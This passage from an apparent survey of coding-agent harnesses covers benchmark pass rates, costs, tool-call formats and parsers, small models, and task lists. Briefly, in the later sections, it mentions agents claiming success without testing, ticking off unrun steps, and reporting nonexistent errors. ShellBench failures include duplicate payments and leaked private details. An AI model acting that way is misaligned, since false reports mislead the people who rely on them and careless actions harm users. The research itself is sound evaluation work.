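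Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small model, also did well with bash alone. It uses about 3 billion parameters at a time, like the Nemotron model that lost most of its successes without typed tools, but it solved 71.5% and 70.3% of the large set in two mini-SWE-agent runs and 69.7% in Claude Code. That fits the view that training matters more than size. However, when Liu and Han turned off the model's reasoning, its pass rate on the hard set fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose slightly in the other two harnesses. A richer harness may partly make up for missing reasoning, although 45 tasks are too few to be confident.

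The results were similar for other kinds of work. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempted 400 spreadsheet tasks twice in each harness, and the results rule out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

### Flip rates

Liu and Han call a task a flip if it passes in one run and fails in another. If $b$ tasks pass only in the first run and $c$ only in the second, out of $n$, the flip rate is

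$$F = \frac{b+c}{n}.$$

On the hard set, the median flip rate was 13% both between two runs of the same harness and between two different harnesses. The flip rate was 26% when the model changed and the harness stayed the same. Pass rates change less than this because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

Equal flip rates rule out some harness effects better than others. Suppose task $t$ succeeds with probability $p_t$ in one harness and $q_t$ in the other. On average, switching harness then produces more flips than rerunning them does, by

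$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(p_t-q_t)^2.$$

If one harness always solved a particular tenth of the tasks and the other never did, switching harnesses would add 10 points to the flip rate. But if one harness made success 10 points more likely on every task, switching to it would raise the pass rate by 10 points and the flip rate by only 1. The flip rates are therefore good evidence that no harness has a large set of tasks that only it can solve, but ruling out a small advantage spread over many tasks requires comparing pass rates.

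Liu and Han also looked for tasks that one harness reliably wins. With the two Qwen models, they found twelve cases in which exactly one of two harnesses solved a task in each of two runs. The same harness succeeded both times in five cases, and the successful harness changed in seven, a split consistent with chance. Agents edited much the same files whichever harness they used. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of files, the overlap was 0.80 between reruns, 0.79 between harnesses and 0.74 between models.

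### What 45 or 445 tasks can detect

A McNemar test counts only the tasks on which two runs disagree, and on the hard set there are only about six. Even if all six favour the same harness, the result is barely significant ($p \approx 0.03$). The test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, is only about half for a difference of 13 points. At the usual rate of disagreement, it can't exceed 62%, however large the difference.

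The large set does much better. If two runs disagree on a share $d$ of $n$ tasks, the smallest difference that a test detects four times in five is roughly

$$\Delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

If runs disagree on 14% of 445 tasks, the smallest detectable difference by this approximation is 5.0 percentage points, close to Liu and Han's exact figure of 5.2. With 45 tasks, the approximation gives 15.6 points, which is impossible because the difference can't exceed the 14% of tasks on which the runs disagree. Halving the detectable difference takes about four times as many attempts.

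Even on the large set, a difference that is significant in one run may not be significant over two. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a significant gap even after correction ($p = 0.024$). Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

A single run is therefore weak evidence for a difference of a few points. By the same formula, the ten-model study, with its 300 issue-repair tasks, could reliably detect differences of at least about 6 points, and most of OpenCode's leads there were smaller.

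In the four-model ablation, two models dropped 15.0 and 23.2 points without typed tools, which is three to five times the detectable difference. Liu and Han tested neither model. Their averages show that no harness is better for models in general, but a harness can still have a large effect on a particular model, and they found two such effects.

### OpenCode's deficit and its lead

On the large set, Qwen3.8-27B solved 70.1% of the tasks in OpenCode, 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han traced much of OpenCode's deficit of 8 to 9 points to a limit on the length of a single response. The model sometimes reasoned for so long that it reached OpenCode's limit of 32,000 tokens before it acted. OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue, so the attempt ended. This happened in 34 attempts, and 33 of them failed, nearly always with no change to the code. Claude Code's limit interrupted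 the model in 52 attempts, but Claude Code prompted it to continue, and only one attempt ended at the limit. No response in mini-SWE-agent came near that length.

Two follow-up tests did not prove the explanation. Raising OpenCode's limit to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks raised successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which could plausibly be chance ($p = 0.076$). Adding Claude Code's prompt to continue raised the pass rate on 41 affected tasks from 58.5% to 63.4%, which is also not significant. The second test was unlikely to show a benefit because the model reached the limit far less often when it retried the tasks. The limit may not be the whole cause. On tasks where neither harness hit a limit, OpenCode still trailed Claude Code by 3.4 points and mini-SWE-agent by 4.6.

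DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash showed the opposite effect. OpenCode solved 27 hard tasks in each run, and mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, a difference of 14 points with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. Liu and Han don't suggest a cause. The difference was the largest of 21 comparisons on the hard set, so it is probably somewhat exaggerated. On the large set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart.

mini-SWE-agent had a weakness of its own, since it never shortens the history. With Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of the 45 attempts in one run overflowed the context window. This cost less than it might seem, because the other two harnesses also failed eight of those tasks.

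### Where the money goes

The next table gives the average cost of one attempt, in yuan except for Claude Opus 5.5. Two figures in the same cell come from separate runs.

| Model and task set | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard | 0.97, 1.06 | 0.56, 0.52 | 1.81, 2.09 | 3.2, 4.0 |
| HY4-Preview, hard | 4.13, 3.20 | 2.41, 1.63 | 2.86, 2.42 | 1.7, 2.0 |
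| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard | 1.02 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, hard | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, large | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.143 | 1.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard | $0.39 | $0.39 | $0.42 | 1.08 |

These differences have three causes. Every step starts with the harness's instructions and tool definitions, which take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Harnesses also differ in what they keep in the history, and Claude Code appears to resend the model's earlier reasoning. Finally, the same model takes more steps in some harnesses than in others.

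With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code sent about 75,000 tokens per step over 88 steps, or 6.6 million per attempt, while OpenCode sent 35,000 per step over 55 steps, or 1.9 million. The extra tokens produced no detectable improvement. Over two runs, the model solved 41 of 90 tasks in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the number of steps affected token use more than the length of the instructions did. The model used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent, which had the shortest instructions, because it took 141 steps there, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and each step added to the history.

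### Removing tools inside one product

Liu and Han also ran a small ablation in Claude Code, with Claude Opus 5 on the hard set of 45 tasks. The unmodified product solved 36, 35 and 35 tasks in three runs. Without its editing tools, and so editing through the shell, it solved 36 and 37 in two runs. Without the shell it solved 34. A release from a year earlier also solved 34, at less than half the cost, mainly because it didn't turn on extended reasoning by default. So few tasks can't rule out a moderate effect, but there is no sign that this model needed either kind of tool in particular.

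*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, by Yang and colleagues, had more data, with three runs of each version. It tested the same tool restrictions in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in Codex with GPT-5.5. On SWE-bench tasks, giving the agent only a tool that runs code made Codex cheaper and may have made Claude Code more expensive, while pass rates barely changed. On 93 computation tasks, the same restriction made Claude Code 24.6% cheaper than the version with bash and reading tools. Codex became 6.7% cheaper, but that difference could be due to chance.

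The opposite results on SWE-bench seem to come from how each agent used the code tool. Codex combined several lookups in one script, so it made 17.1 tool calls per task instead of 22.9, in about the same number of steps. It also wrote scripts that printed less, and its longest outputs shrank by more than half. Claude Code had to write a script for every edit, and the model's output grew by 40%. Removing only Codex's editing tools raised its cost by 4.8%, so having fewer tools did not save money by itself. The Codex results call for some caution because the restriction was only an instruction in the prompt, although a check of one run per task found that the agent almost never called the forbidden editing tool.

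### Terminal and everyday tasks

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found small differences in pass rate. They ran two models once on each of 50 command-line tasks in three open-source harnesses, for 300 attempts. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. Even the 8-point gap is at the edge of significance. The paper's own counts of solved tasks also differ from these percentages by up to two tasks.

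The headline result is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Much of that gap may come from a difference in how tokens are reported. With Qwen, Goose's reported total averages only about 750 tokens per turn, less than the fixed instructions in mini-SWE-agent, while OpenCode's averages about 26,000. A harness that resends its history is very unlikely to use so few, so Goose's total probably omits most of the repeated text. OpenCode used only 1.4 to 1.8 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands, which reports tokens in the same way as OpenCode.

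The evidence that the harness matters is stronger for everyday tasks. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in five harnesses on 100 jobs, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Each of the 84,600 attempts passed only if it met every criterion for correctness and safety. The best and worst models in the same harness were typically 47.9 points apart, while the best and worst harnesses for the same model were typically 8.3 points apart. Each pairing of model and harness had nine attempts per task. The variation between repeated rounds suggests that five identical harnesses would differ by only 2 or 3 points, so most of the 8.3-point gap probably reflects real differences between harnesses.

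No harness was best for every model here either, and the five harnesses' averages ranged only from 42.2% to 44.7%. All five OpenAI models scored lowest in Claude Code, although two of them did almost as badly in Codex, but MiMo-V2.6-Pro solved 35.4% in Claude Code and 19.6% in Codex. Among the five strongest models, the typical spread between harnesses (9.6 points) was slightly larger than the spread between models (7.9), partly because picking the top five selects models with similar scores.

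The strict grading may magnify these differences. In the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right place, but 518 failed only because they didn't name all the files they had relied on. A harness can lose many points on such a task if its instructions encourage short answers. Technical faults also affect scores. In Claude Code, 18.9% of attempts by Meta's Muse Wonder Full failed every criterion, which usually means the agent delivered nothing.

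The best harness can also change with the task. On these everyday jobs, GPT-6 Astra did worst in Claude Code, scoring 55.4% compared with 62% to 65% in the other harnesses. In *RIFT*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the same model rebuild rooms from photographs as working 3D simulations. It did best in Claude Code there, averaging 43.8 out of 100, compared with 42.5 with bash alone and 39.7 in Codex. They tested 30 tasks and report no reruns, so only the larger differences in their results deserve much weight.

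### Safety in everyday tasks

In ShellBench, 17.1% of all attempts failed at least one safety criterion, as did 11.2% of the attempts that met every correctness criterion. Typical failures were recommending a duplicate payment or including private details in a message.

The choice of harness made little difference to the failure rate, which ranged from 16.1% in Codex to 18.1% in Claude Code. Leaving out attempts that failed every criterion narrows the range to 15.7% to 16.6%. The rate varied more between models, from 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 26.1% for GLM-5.3 Flash. But all five harnesses are general-purpose, so the comparison doesn't test whether a narrow tool catalogue would prevent such failures.

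These rates measure harm only roughly. An agent can fail some criteria by leaving something out, such as a plan for collecting a child from school. Koc and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol to grade 90 of the 100 tasks. When people checked a sample of its safety verdicts, they agreed with 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 failures.

### What harness studies leave out

Readers often can't tell which harness a study tested. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Baltes and Treude, 2026) examined 325 experiments from 146 peer-reviewed papers. Only 15 experiments gave the exact version of every harness, and only 5 gave the dates of the runs. Researchers shared the full record of every attempt for 31 experiments and reported how much repeated attempts varied for 93. Of the 226 experiments that compared harnesses, 35 never changed the harness without also changing something else. AI models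 did most of the annotation and did not open linked code, which may contain some of the missing versions.

Versions matter because harnesses change quickly. Baltes and Treude cite a comparison of 35 releases of the coding agent Qwen Code, all running the same model. Token use per task rose from about 391,000 to 668,000 with no gain in tasks solved. Even Liu and Han, who recorded their versions, used several releases of Claude Code during the study.

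The model can also change unnoticed. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers replace a model without changing its name. Services that resell access may offer versions with different numerical precision under one name, so a rerun through such a service may include changes that the researchers can't see.

Baltes and Treude want researchers to share a reference harness with a fixed release and to add each feature as a separately versioned extension. They plan to start with Pi, one of the harnesses in ShellBench, and run the same tasks with 16 combinations of five features, including a permission gate, a plan mode and a to-do list. This would show how each feature changes the effect of the others.

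## Malformed tool calls, error messages and small models

An agent can choose the right action and still fail because it can't write the action in a form the harness accepts. In a June 2026 study of agents that operate a phone by command line, four simple commands raised GPT-5.3 Codex's pass rate by 11.8 points in one harness and 14.3 in another, mainly because they handled quotation marks. The same commands changed the results of three other models by at most 1.4 points. In other experiments, models seemed unable to use tools because the harnesses didn't recognise their calls at all. Fixing the format doesn't always help agents finish more tasks, though, because some models also choose poor actions.

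### Between a decision and an action

| Failure | Example | What the agent gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Broken quoting | An apostrophe in a note ends the quoted text early | A shell error, or the wrong text and no error |
| Wrong argument | The agent supplies `file` where the tool requires `path` | Usually a validation error |
| Missing tool | The agent calls an edit tool when the harness offers only bash | An error, or the end of the attempt |
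| Unrecognised call | The agent writes a sound request without the markers the harness looks for | Nothing, as if it had made no request |

An unrecognised call is the hardest of these to notice, because the log looks as if the model made no tool call. Calls to missing tools are easier to notice. In Fan and colleagues' ablation, they ended 66% of the 30B model's bash-only attempts on Terminal-Bench.

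A malformed tool call doesn't show whether the model's plan was sound. One way to find out is to change only the call format and keep the model and tasks fixed. If the pass rate jumps, the plans were sound and the old format was the obstacle. If valid calls become common but the pass rate doesn't change, the problem is more likely the model's choice of actions.

### Operating a phone from a command line

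Most phone agents look at screenshots and tap the screen. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, instead had coding agents use the Android Debug Bridge (`adb`), which sends commands from a computer to a phone. They ran every combination of model and harness three times on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 apps. Thirteen of the tasks need the screen, camera or microphone, so these agents could score at most 88.8%.

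With bash alone, the agents wrote raw `adb` commands. In the other version they could also use `read-file`, `write-file`, `find-files` and `sql`, which queries a database. The agents type these commands in the same shell, so adding them doesn't restrict what the agents can do. The commands mainly handle the quoting and encoding of text sent to the phone.

| Harness | Model | Bash only | With four tools | Change (points) | Change in cost |
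|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.8% | 71.8% | 0.0 | +3.3% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.5% | 66.1% | −1.4 | −0.9% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.5% | 70.7% | +1.2 | −13.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5.3 Codex | 49.7% | 61.5% | +11.8 | −23.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent | MiniMax M2.7 | 57.2% | 58.3% | +1.1 | +0.9% |
| Terminus 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 59.8% | +0.9 | −4.5% |
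| Terminus 2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 63.2% | +14.3 | −28.1% |
| Terminus 2 | MiniMax M2.7 | 55.2% | 55.2% | 0.0 | −4.4% |

The gain from tools seems to depend more on a specific difficulty with quoting than on general weakness. Gu and colleagues conclude that tools help weaker models, since GPT-5.3 Codex had the lowest scores with bash alone. But the tools did almost nothing for MiniMax M2.7, which scored lower than GPT-5.3 Codex once both had them. On MobileWorld, a harder set of phone tasks, MiniMax M2.7 solved 16.8% and GPT-5.3 Codex 36.2%.

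GPT-5.3 Codex came after OpenAI began training its models to propose shell commands, so practice with an ordinary shell evidently doesn't remove that difficulty. Commands for a phone are harder to write because they pass through two shells, one on the computer and one on the phone, and each interprets the quotation marks.

With the tools, the share of GPT-5.3 Codex's failed attempts that ended too early fell from 26% to 12%, while failures from weak checking or from actions that didn't match the model's reasoning became more common. Some of the gain may therefore come from attempts the agent would otherwise have abandoned after a run of shell errors.

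### One apostrophe, seven steps

In one task, the agent had to create a note that mentions a café called "L'amour". A shell reads text between two single quotation marks as one string, and an apostrophe is the same character as a single quotation mark. A command such as `adb shell 'echo "Cafe L'amour" > note.md'` therefore fails, because the shell ends the string after the L and is left with an unmatched quotation mark. The usual workaround is to replace the apostrophe with `'"'"'`, which closes the string, adds an apostrophe inside double quotation marks and reopens the string.

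GPT-5.3 Codex used the workaround in its seventh step. It also chained two checks to the command with `&&`, which tells a shell to run the next command if the last one succeeded. The phone interface split the line at each `&&`, cutting through the quoted text, and returned three errors: an unclosed quotation mark, a missing argument for `ls` and an unknown command, `cat`. The agent then tried sending the text another way, which created an empty file. It made the quoting error again, tried the other way again and twice found that the file was still empty. In step 13 it left out the chained checks and the note came out correctly, six steps after the errors about `ls` and `cat` had first pointed to those checks.

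With the tools, a single `write-file` call created the note. The tool encodes the text in base64, which uses only letters, digits and a few symbols, so the shell can't misinterpret it. An agent could encode the text itself in bash, but GPT-5.3 Codex didn't. The attempt with the tools took 7 steps instead of 17 and used 46% fewer input tokens. Both attempts passed, so the example explains the lower token use but not the higher pass rate.

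A second pair of attempts shows that quoting errors can also contribute to failing a task. The agent had to copy three recipes from a text file into a recipe app's database. With bash alone, nested quotation marks broke several of its commands. It eventually got the structure of the table, but its sample queries used a column that didn't exist, so it never saw an existing recipe. It then filled two unused fields with NULL, the database's marker for a missing value, but the test required empty text. With the `sql` tool, the agent read ten existing recipes, copied their format and passed. The wrong column name also contributed to the failure with bash.

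### Schemas and validation messages

A typed tool avoids many of these problems because its arguments don't pass through a shell. The model still has to supply the right arguments, which designers usually describe in a schema, a machine-readable list of each argument's name, type and allowed values. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, tested how much the description matters by giving a model the same information about its tools as ordinary prose, as a strict schema, and as the same schema with error messages that identify the faulty argument. The model had 3 to 12 steps to diagnose faults from logs, settings and a small code project.

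| Average per attempt | Prose | Schema | Schema with detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid but poorly chosen calls | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Schemas reduced invalid calls by about a third, but this didn't help the model. Invalid and failed calls together fell by 2.21 per attempt, while poorly chosen calls rose by 2.10. Nearly every call that the schemas made valid seems to have been useless, such as a search unrelated to the fault. The model's trouble with the format had partly hidden its trouble choosing useful calls.

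The detailed error messages made no difference, but that result is probably weak evidence about larger models. Sigdel and Baral tested one 0.5-billion-parameter model on eight tasks, and it solved none of them under any condition, so the experiment could not detect a benefit to task success. In SWE-agent, fuller error messages helped GPT-4 Turbo, a far more capable model.

A harness can also enforce a schema while the model is writing, so that the model can't produce an invalid call. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on 100 programming problems. The model had one tool, `run_tests`, but on 23 problems it tried to call the function that the problem had asked it to write. With a more detailed schema, it still made 22 such calls, and asking it to write down its thoughts first raised the number to 59. Enforcing the schema cut wrong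 calls from 22 to zero and raised the number of solved problems from 44 to 61. Enforcement corrected the model's choice of tool as well as the format of its calls because only one tool was available. With more tools, the model could still choose the wrong one.

### Requests the parser misses

Sometimes a model makes a sensible tool call and the harness doesn't act on it. The server that runs an open model uses a template to tell the model which tools it has and how to mark a call, then a parser to find those marks in the reply. If the model marks its calls differently, the parser finds nothing, and the server reports success with an empty list of calls, as it would if the model hadn't tried to call a tool.

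Wang and Sang found this mismatch when they ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with a setup recommended for the wider Qwen2.5 family. The model scored 0% on a standard set of simple function calls, but 96% with a template and parser made for it. On tasks that take several turns, its score rose from 0% to 19%. The recommended setup had missed well-formed requests in 166 of 200 replies.

The fault would be hard to find by changing one thing at a time, because replacing either the template or the parser alone recovered none of the 200 requests. Replacing both recovered 196.

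The mismatch also hid differences between models. The server reported zero tool calls for all five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. A pattern search of the raw replies to 100 programming problems found likely tool calls in 0, 4, 21, 36 and 80 of them, from the smallest model to the largest. The server missed at most two calls per hundred from Qwen3 models, whose format matched the parser, so model size alone didn't cause the problem.

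Recovering the requests increased tool use much more than it increased the number of tasks solved. On 115 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, the repaired setup raised the number of executed calls from 0 to 636, but the model solved 10 tasks instead of 7, a difference that could easily be chance. On the 100 programming problems, the 7B model went from 53 solved to 62, which was also not a significant difference.

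Training produced a similar result. Wang and Sang trained the 7B model for 150 steps, once with the mismatched parser and once with a working one. The model ran its tool 10 times with the mismatched parser and 16,844 times with the working one. It solved 430 of 542 test problems before training, 430 after training with the mismatched parser, and 427 after training with the working one. With only one run of each, a small benefit from the working parser remains possible.

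### Models tied to the harness they learned in

A model's preferred format comes from its training, and most open datasets for training coding agents come from a single harness, OpenHands. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) compares four models trained further as coding agents with the models they started from, testing all of them on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses. Two of the four, SWE-Lego and Nebius, were trained on OpenHands trajectories, and the other two on different data.

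| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no extra training | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no extra training | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

Nebius scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. The cause is clearer for SWE-Lego, which lost 44 points in OpenCode. OpenCode's parser couldn't read the format of the model's tool calls, so most attempts contained no recognised action. The model can still repair code, since it fixes 44% of the issues in Claude Code.

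The other drops are harder to explain. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute them largely to planning habits, since harnesses differ in whether they require a plan and in how they divide the work. But when they had two of the models write a plan first, scores in Claude Code and OpenCode rose by only 1.8 to 2.4 points, a small part of Nex-N1's 24-point deficit in OpenCode. Plans from stronger models helped much more, but such a plan may simply include the bug's location.

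The extra training usually helped outside OpenHands too, where the trained model beat the one it started from in 11 of 12 results. Most of these models improved everywhere but gained the most in OpenHands, though SWE-Lego gained more in mini-SWE-agent (29.6 points) than in OpenHands (23.6). The gaps may be somewhat exaggerated, because the OpenHands scores of all four trained models come from earlier reports, whose settings may differ.

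However, training can also hurt performance. In *CoTrace* (2026), a model solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Lite in mini-SWE-agent before supervised training on example trajectories and 24.7% after it. The trained model solved 35.0% in the harness developed alongside it, and the number of attempts that ended without a fix fell from 155 to 64. The trained model therefore produced a fix in 91 more attempts but solved only 31 more tasks, so many of the additional fixes were wrong.

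### Models small enough for a laptop

The smallest models have the most trouble with formats. At the end of 2025, Couch found no model that could both run comfortably on a laptop and make a basic change to a code project (*8B LLMs can almost do basic agentic coding*, 2026). By September 2026, the 8-billion-parameter Granite 4.2 made a simpler change in 8 of 10 attempts.

Wang and Huang (2026) built *Mingbird*, a harness for running models with one to nine billion parameters on an ordinary Windows computer. It blocks repeated calls, repairs some malformed arguments and checks that files exist before it lets the model finish. They compared it with three other harnesses on 18 tasks that require producing files, scored from 0 to 1. A 2B model averaged 0.821 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of the others. With a 4B model the scores were 0.876 and 0.801, a difference that could be chance. The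 larger models, included as controls, scored 0.906 against 0.772 at 12B and 0.941 against 0.896 at 35B.

Mingbird's developers also wrote the tasks and the scoring, which may favour their design. The large gap at 2B also appeared with a model from another family (0.779 against 0.239). *Honey, I Shrunk the Coding Agent*, from a separate project by itayinbarr, reports a similar pattern on a public benchmark of coding exercises. A 9B model scored 45.56% in a harness adapted to small models and 19.11% in Aider, an established coding assistant.

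With the 2B model, attempts in the other harnesses rarely produced even a wrong answer. Of these 54 attempts, 53 stopped within two minutes, although each had at least 90 minutes. In their follow-up on very small models, Wang and Huang looked more closely at why attempts stopped. The 4.7B model could clearly do the tasks, since it scored 0.893 in pi, a minimal harness with four tools. But it scored only 0.150 in mini-SWE-agent, which requires a command block in every reply, and 16 of its 18 attempts there ran into repeated format errors. A 3.7B model from another family never had this problem, so the cause was probably training more than size.

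The 0.75B model scored only 0.172 in pi, so a more familiar format wasn't enough for it. In one task it had to look inside a folder with a space in its name. Pi has no tool for listing folders, so the model used bash, left out the quotation marks around the name and got the error "too many arguments". The error was accurate, but the model made 274 such calls, 273 of them identical, and got the same error every time until the context window was full.

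In Mingbird, the same model scored 0.786 on this task. Mingbird's tools take the folder as a separate argument, which removes the quoting problem. The model still kept repeating a call, so the harness disabled that call and later cleared most of the history. The model then wrote the file. When Wang and Huang switched off only the rule that blocks repeated calls, the 0.75B model's average score fell by 0.411. On eight of the 18 tasks, it produced a required file only with the rule on, and the reverse never happened.

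The evidence for the rest of Mingbird's design is weaker. In the original study, most of its end-of-task checks together added 0.152 to the 2B model's score. In the follow-up, a similar set of checks added at most 0.117, and none of its effects differed clearly from zero. Six attempts to trigger the repair of malformed arguments failed because the model's arguments already had the right type.

Messages telling the model to change its approach worked inconsistently. Mingbird cuts long output down to its last 2,500 characters and tells the model to save the output to a file if it needs the rest. In one test the 2B model saved the output and searched the file, but in another it ignored the advice and reported three error lines that didn't exist. Wang and Huang suggest saving long output to a file automatically instead of relying on the model to do it.

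### Too little room to work

A small context window can make a model look weak even when it writes valid calls. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in two versions of a harness, with a window of 20,480 tokens. The basic version kept the full history and ended the attempt when the window was full. The other version shortened older results once the prompt filled half the window, but kept the newest four in full. When it detected repeated failures or long stretches of reading without an edit, it sent the model an instruction to try something else. It also had a few rules that corrected predictable command problems, such as a test command in the wrong form.

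These changes raised the number of solved SWE-bench Verified tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. On 316 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, with a window of 49,152 tokens, the number rose from 31 to 72. The same settings also helped three other models on the Verified tasks.

With a window of 262,144 tokens, the two versions did about equally well on both benchmarks. In Liu and Han's study, the same model solved about 70% of the large set in mini-SWE-agent without any of these changes. Much of the model's weakness in the small window therefore came from a lack of space. Lewis tested all the changes together, so the results don't show how much the messages about repeated failures contributed.

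## Task lists and completion checks

An agent that writes every tool call correctly can still forget part of its task, drift away from it, stop too early or report success without testing. Developers use task lists and completion checks to prevent these failures, with mixed results. In one test, a small model with a to-do list used nearly three times as many tokens on easy problems and solved fewer hard ones than it did without the list. Three open models controlling a simulated robot did better when the harness blocked any tool that wasn't next in their plan. Anthropic has turned off Claude Code's task list by default for its newer models, but users can set a separate check that keeps the agent working until it meets a stated condition.

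### Five designs, from loose to strict

| Design | What the harness does | Failure it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Optional task list | Stores a list if the agent chooses to write one | Forgetting a step |
| Repeated list | Shows the list or a briefing again before every turn | Drifting from the goal |
| One active item | Accepts a list only if at most one item is in progress | Drifting between half-finished steps |
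| Enforced plan | Refuses any tool except the next one in the plan | Drifting, or repeating the same call |
| Completion check | Sends the agent back to work when it tries to finish | Stopping early, or claiming success without testing |

A task list doesn't restrict what an agent can do. The agent can tick off "run the tests" without running them, and even if the list allows only one active item, an agent with "fix the parser" in progress can still edit the documentation. An enforced plan restricts the agent's actions while it works, whereas a completion check applies only when the agent tries to finish.

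Repeating the list helps because models tend to make less use of text in the middle of a long prompt. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that, before every step, adds a briefing after the latest result. It removes the briefing once the model has replied, so old briefings don't fill up the history. *CP-Agent* (Szeider, 2025) describes a harness for solving puzzles and timetables that keeps every version of the agent's list in the history. The agent can always see its earlier lists, but the harness has to resend all of them at every step.

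### A to-do list for constraint problems

In constraint programming, a person or an agent describes a problem as a set of rules, and a solver looks for an answer that satisfies all of them. Szeider's agent writes the rules in Python, runs the solver and revises the program if something goes wrong. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no task list, it solved all 101 problems in a benchmark in each of three runs.

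Szeider tested the list with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 20 easy and 20 hard problems. The list tool requires a description, a status and a priority for each item, and allows only one item in progress. Sonnet had solved each easy problem within 27 seconds and needed at least 58 seconds for each hard one. Haiku attempted every problem three times with the tool and three times without it.

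| | Without list | With list |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems solved | 59 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Tokens per easy attempt | 15,000 | 44,000 |
| Time per easy attempt | 18 s | 38 s |
| Hard problems solved | 52 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Tokens per hard attempt | 209,000 | 295,000 |
| Time per hard attempt | 98 s | 124 s |

The list helped Haiku on three hard problems. With it, Haiku solved a number crossword twice instead of never, a sports timetable once instead of never, and a party-planning problem twice instead of once. But Haiku went from three successes to none on a basketball timetable, a crew-assignment problem and the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. It also had one fewer success on each of two other problems.

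Szeider's explanation is that a list gives structure to long work but can also distract the agent. The token counts partly support this. On the sports timetable, token use rose from 112,000 to 712,000 per attempt, far more than the list alone would normally add, so the agent probably kept trying longer. On the river puzzle, token use more than quadrupled and every attempt failed, which looks more like distraction.

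The basketball timetable fits neither description. With the list, Haiku used a quarter as many tokens and finished in 119 seconds, compared with 303 without it. Haiku may have stopped because it had ticked off the last item, but this is a guess, since Szeider doesn't report what went wrong in the failed attempts. The two strongest models that Fan and colleagues tested also stopped sooner with a list, but their pass rates barely changed.

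The increase in token use is much more certain than the drop in success. Haiku used more tokens with the list on all 20 easy problems and on 18 of the 20 hard ones. Its success rate fell on five hard problems and rose on three, so the net loss depends heavily on which problems were in the set. If the list were equally likely to raise or lower success by the observed amount on each of those eight problems, a net change of at least seven successes would occur about a third of the time. Haiku's results on the basketball timetable also vary without a list. It solved that problem in all three attempts here, but in only one of three in another of Szeider's experiments.

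Szeider now leaves the list tool off by default. A prompt with fewer than 50 lines of instructions did at least as well as an earlier, more detailed one of about 800 lines.

### Storing a plan and enforcing it

A plan could help because writing it makes the model think ahead, because the model can reread it later, or because the harness makes the model follow it. *Bridging Thought and Action* (Mahmud, Dhurubo and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities separately with an agent that controls a mobile robot. The agent used ROSA, a harness from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that gives a language model tools for operating a robot.

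In the strictest version, the model first writes a plan $P = \langle a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n \rangle$, which lists the tools it will use in order. Let $\pi(a \mid s_t, P)$ be the probability that the agent uses tool $a$ at step $t$, given what it can observe, $s_t$. The harness then sets

$$\pi(a \mid s_t, P) = 0 \quad \text{for every } a \neq a_t,$$

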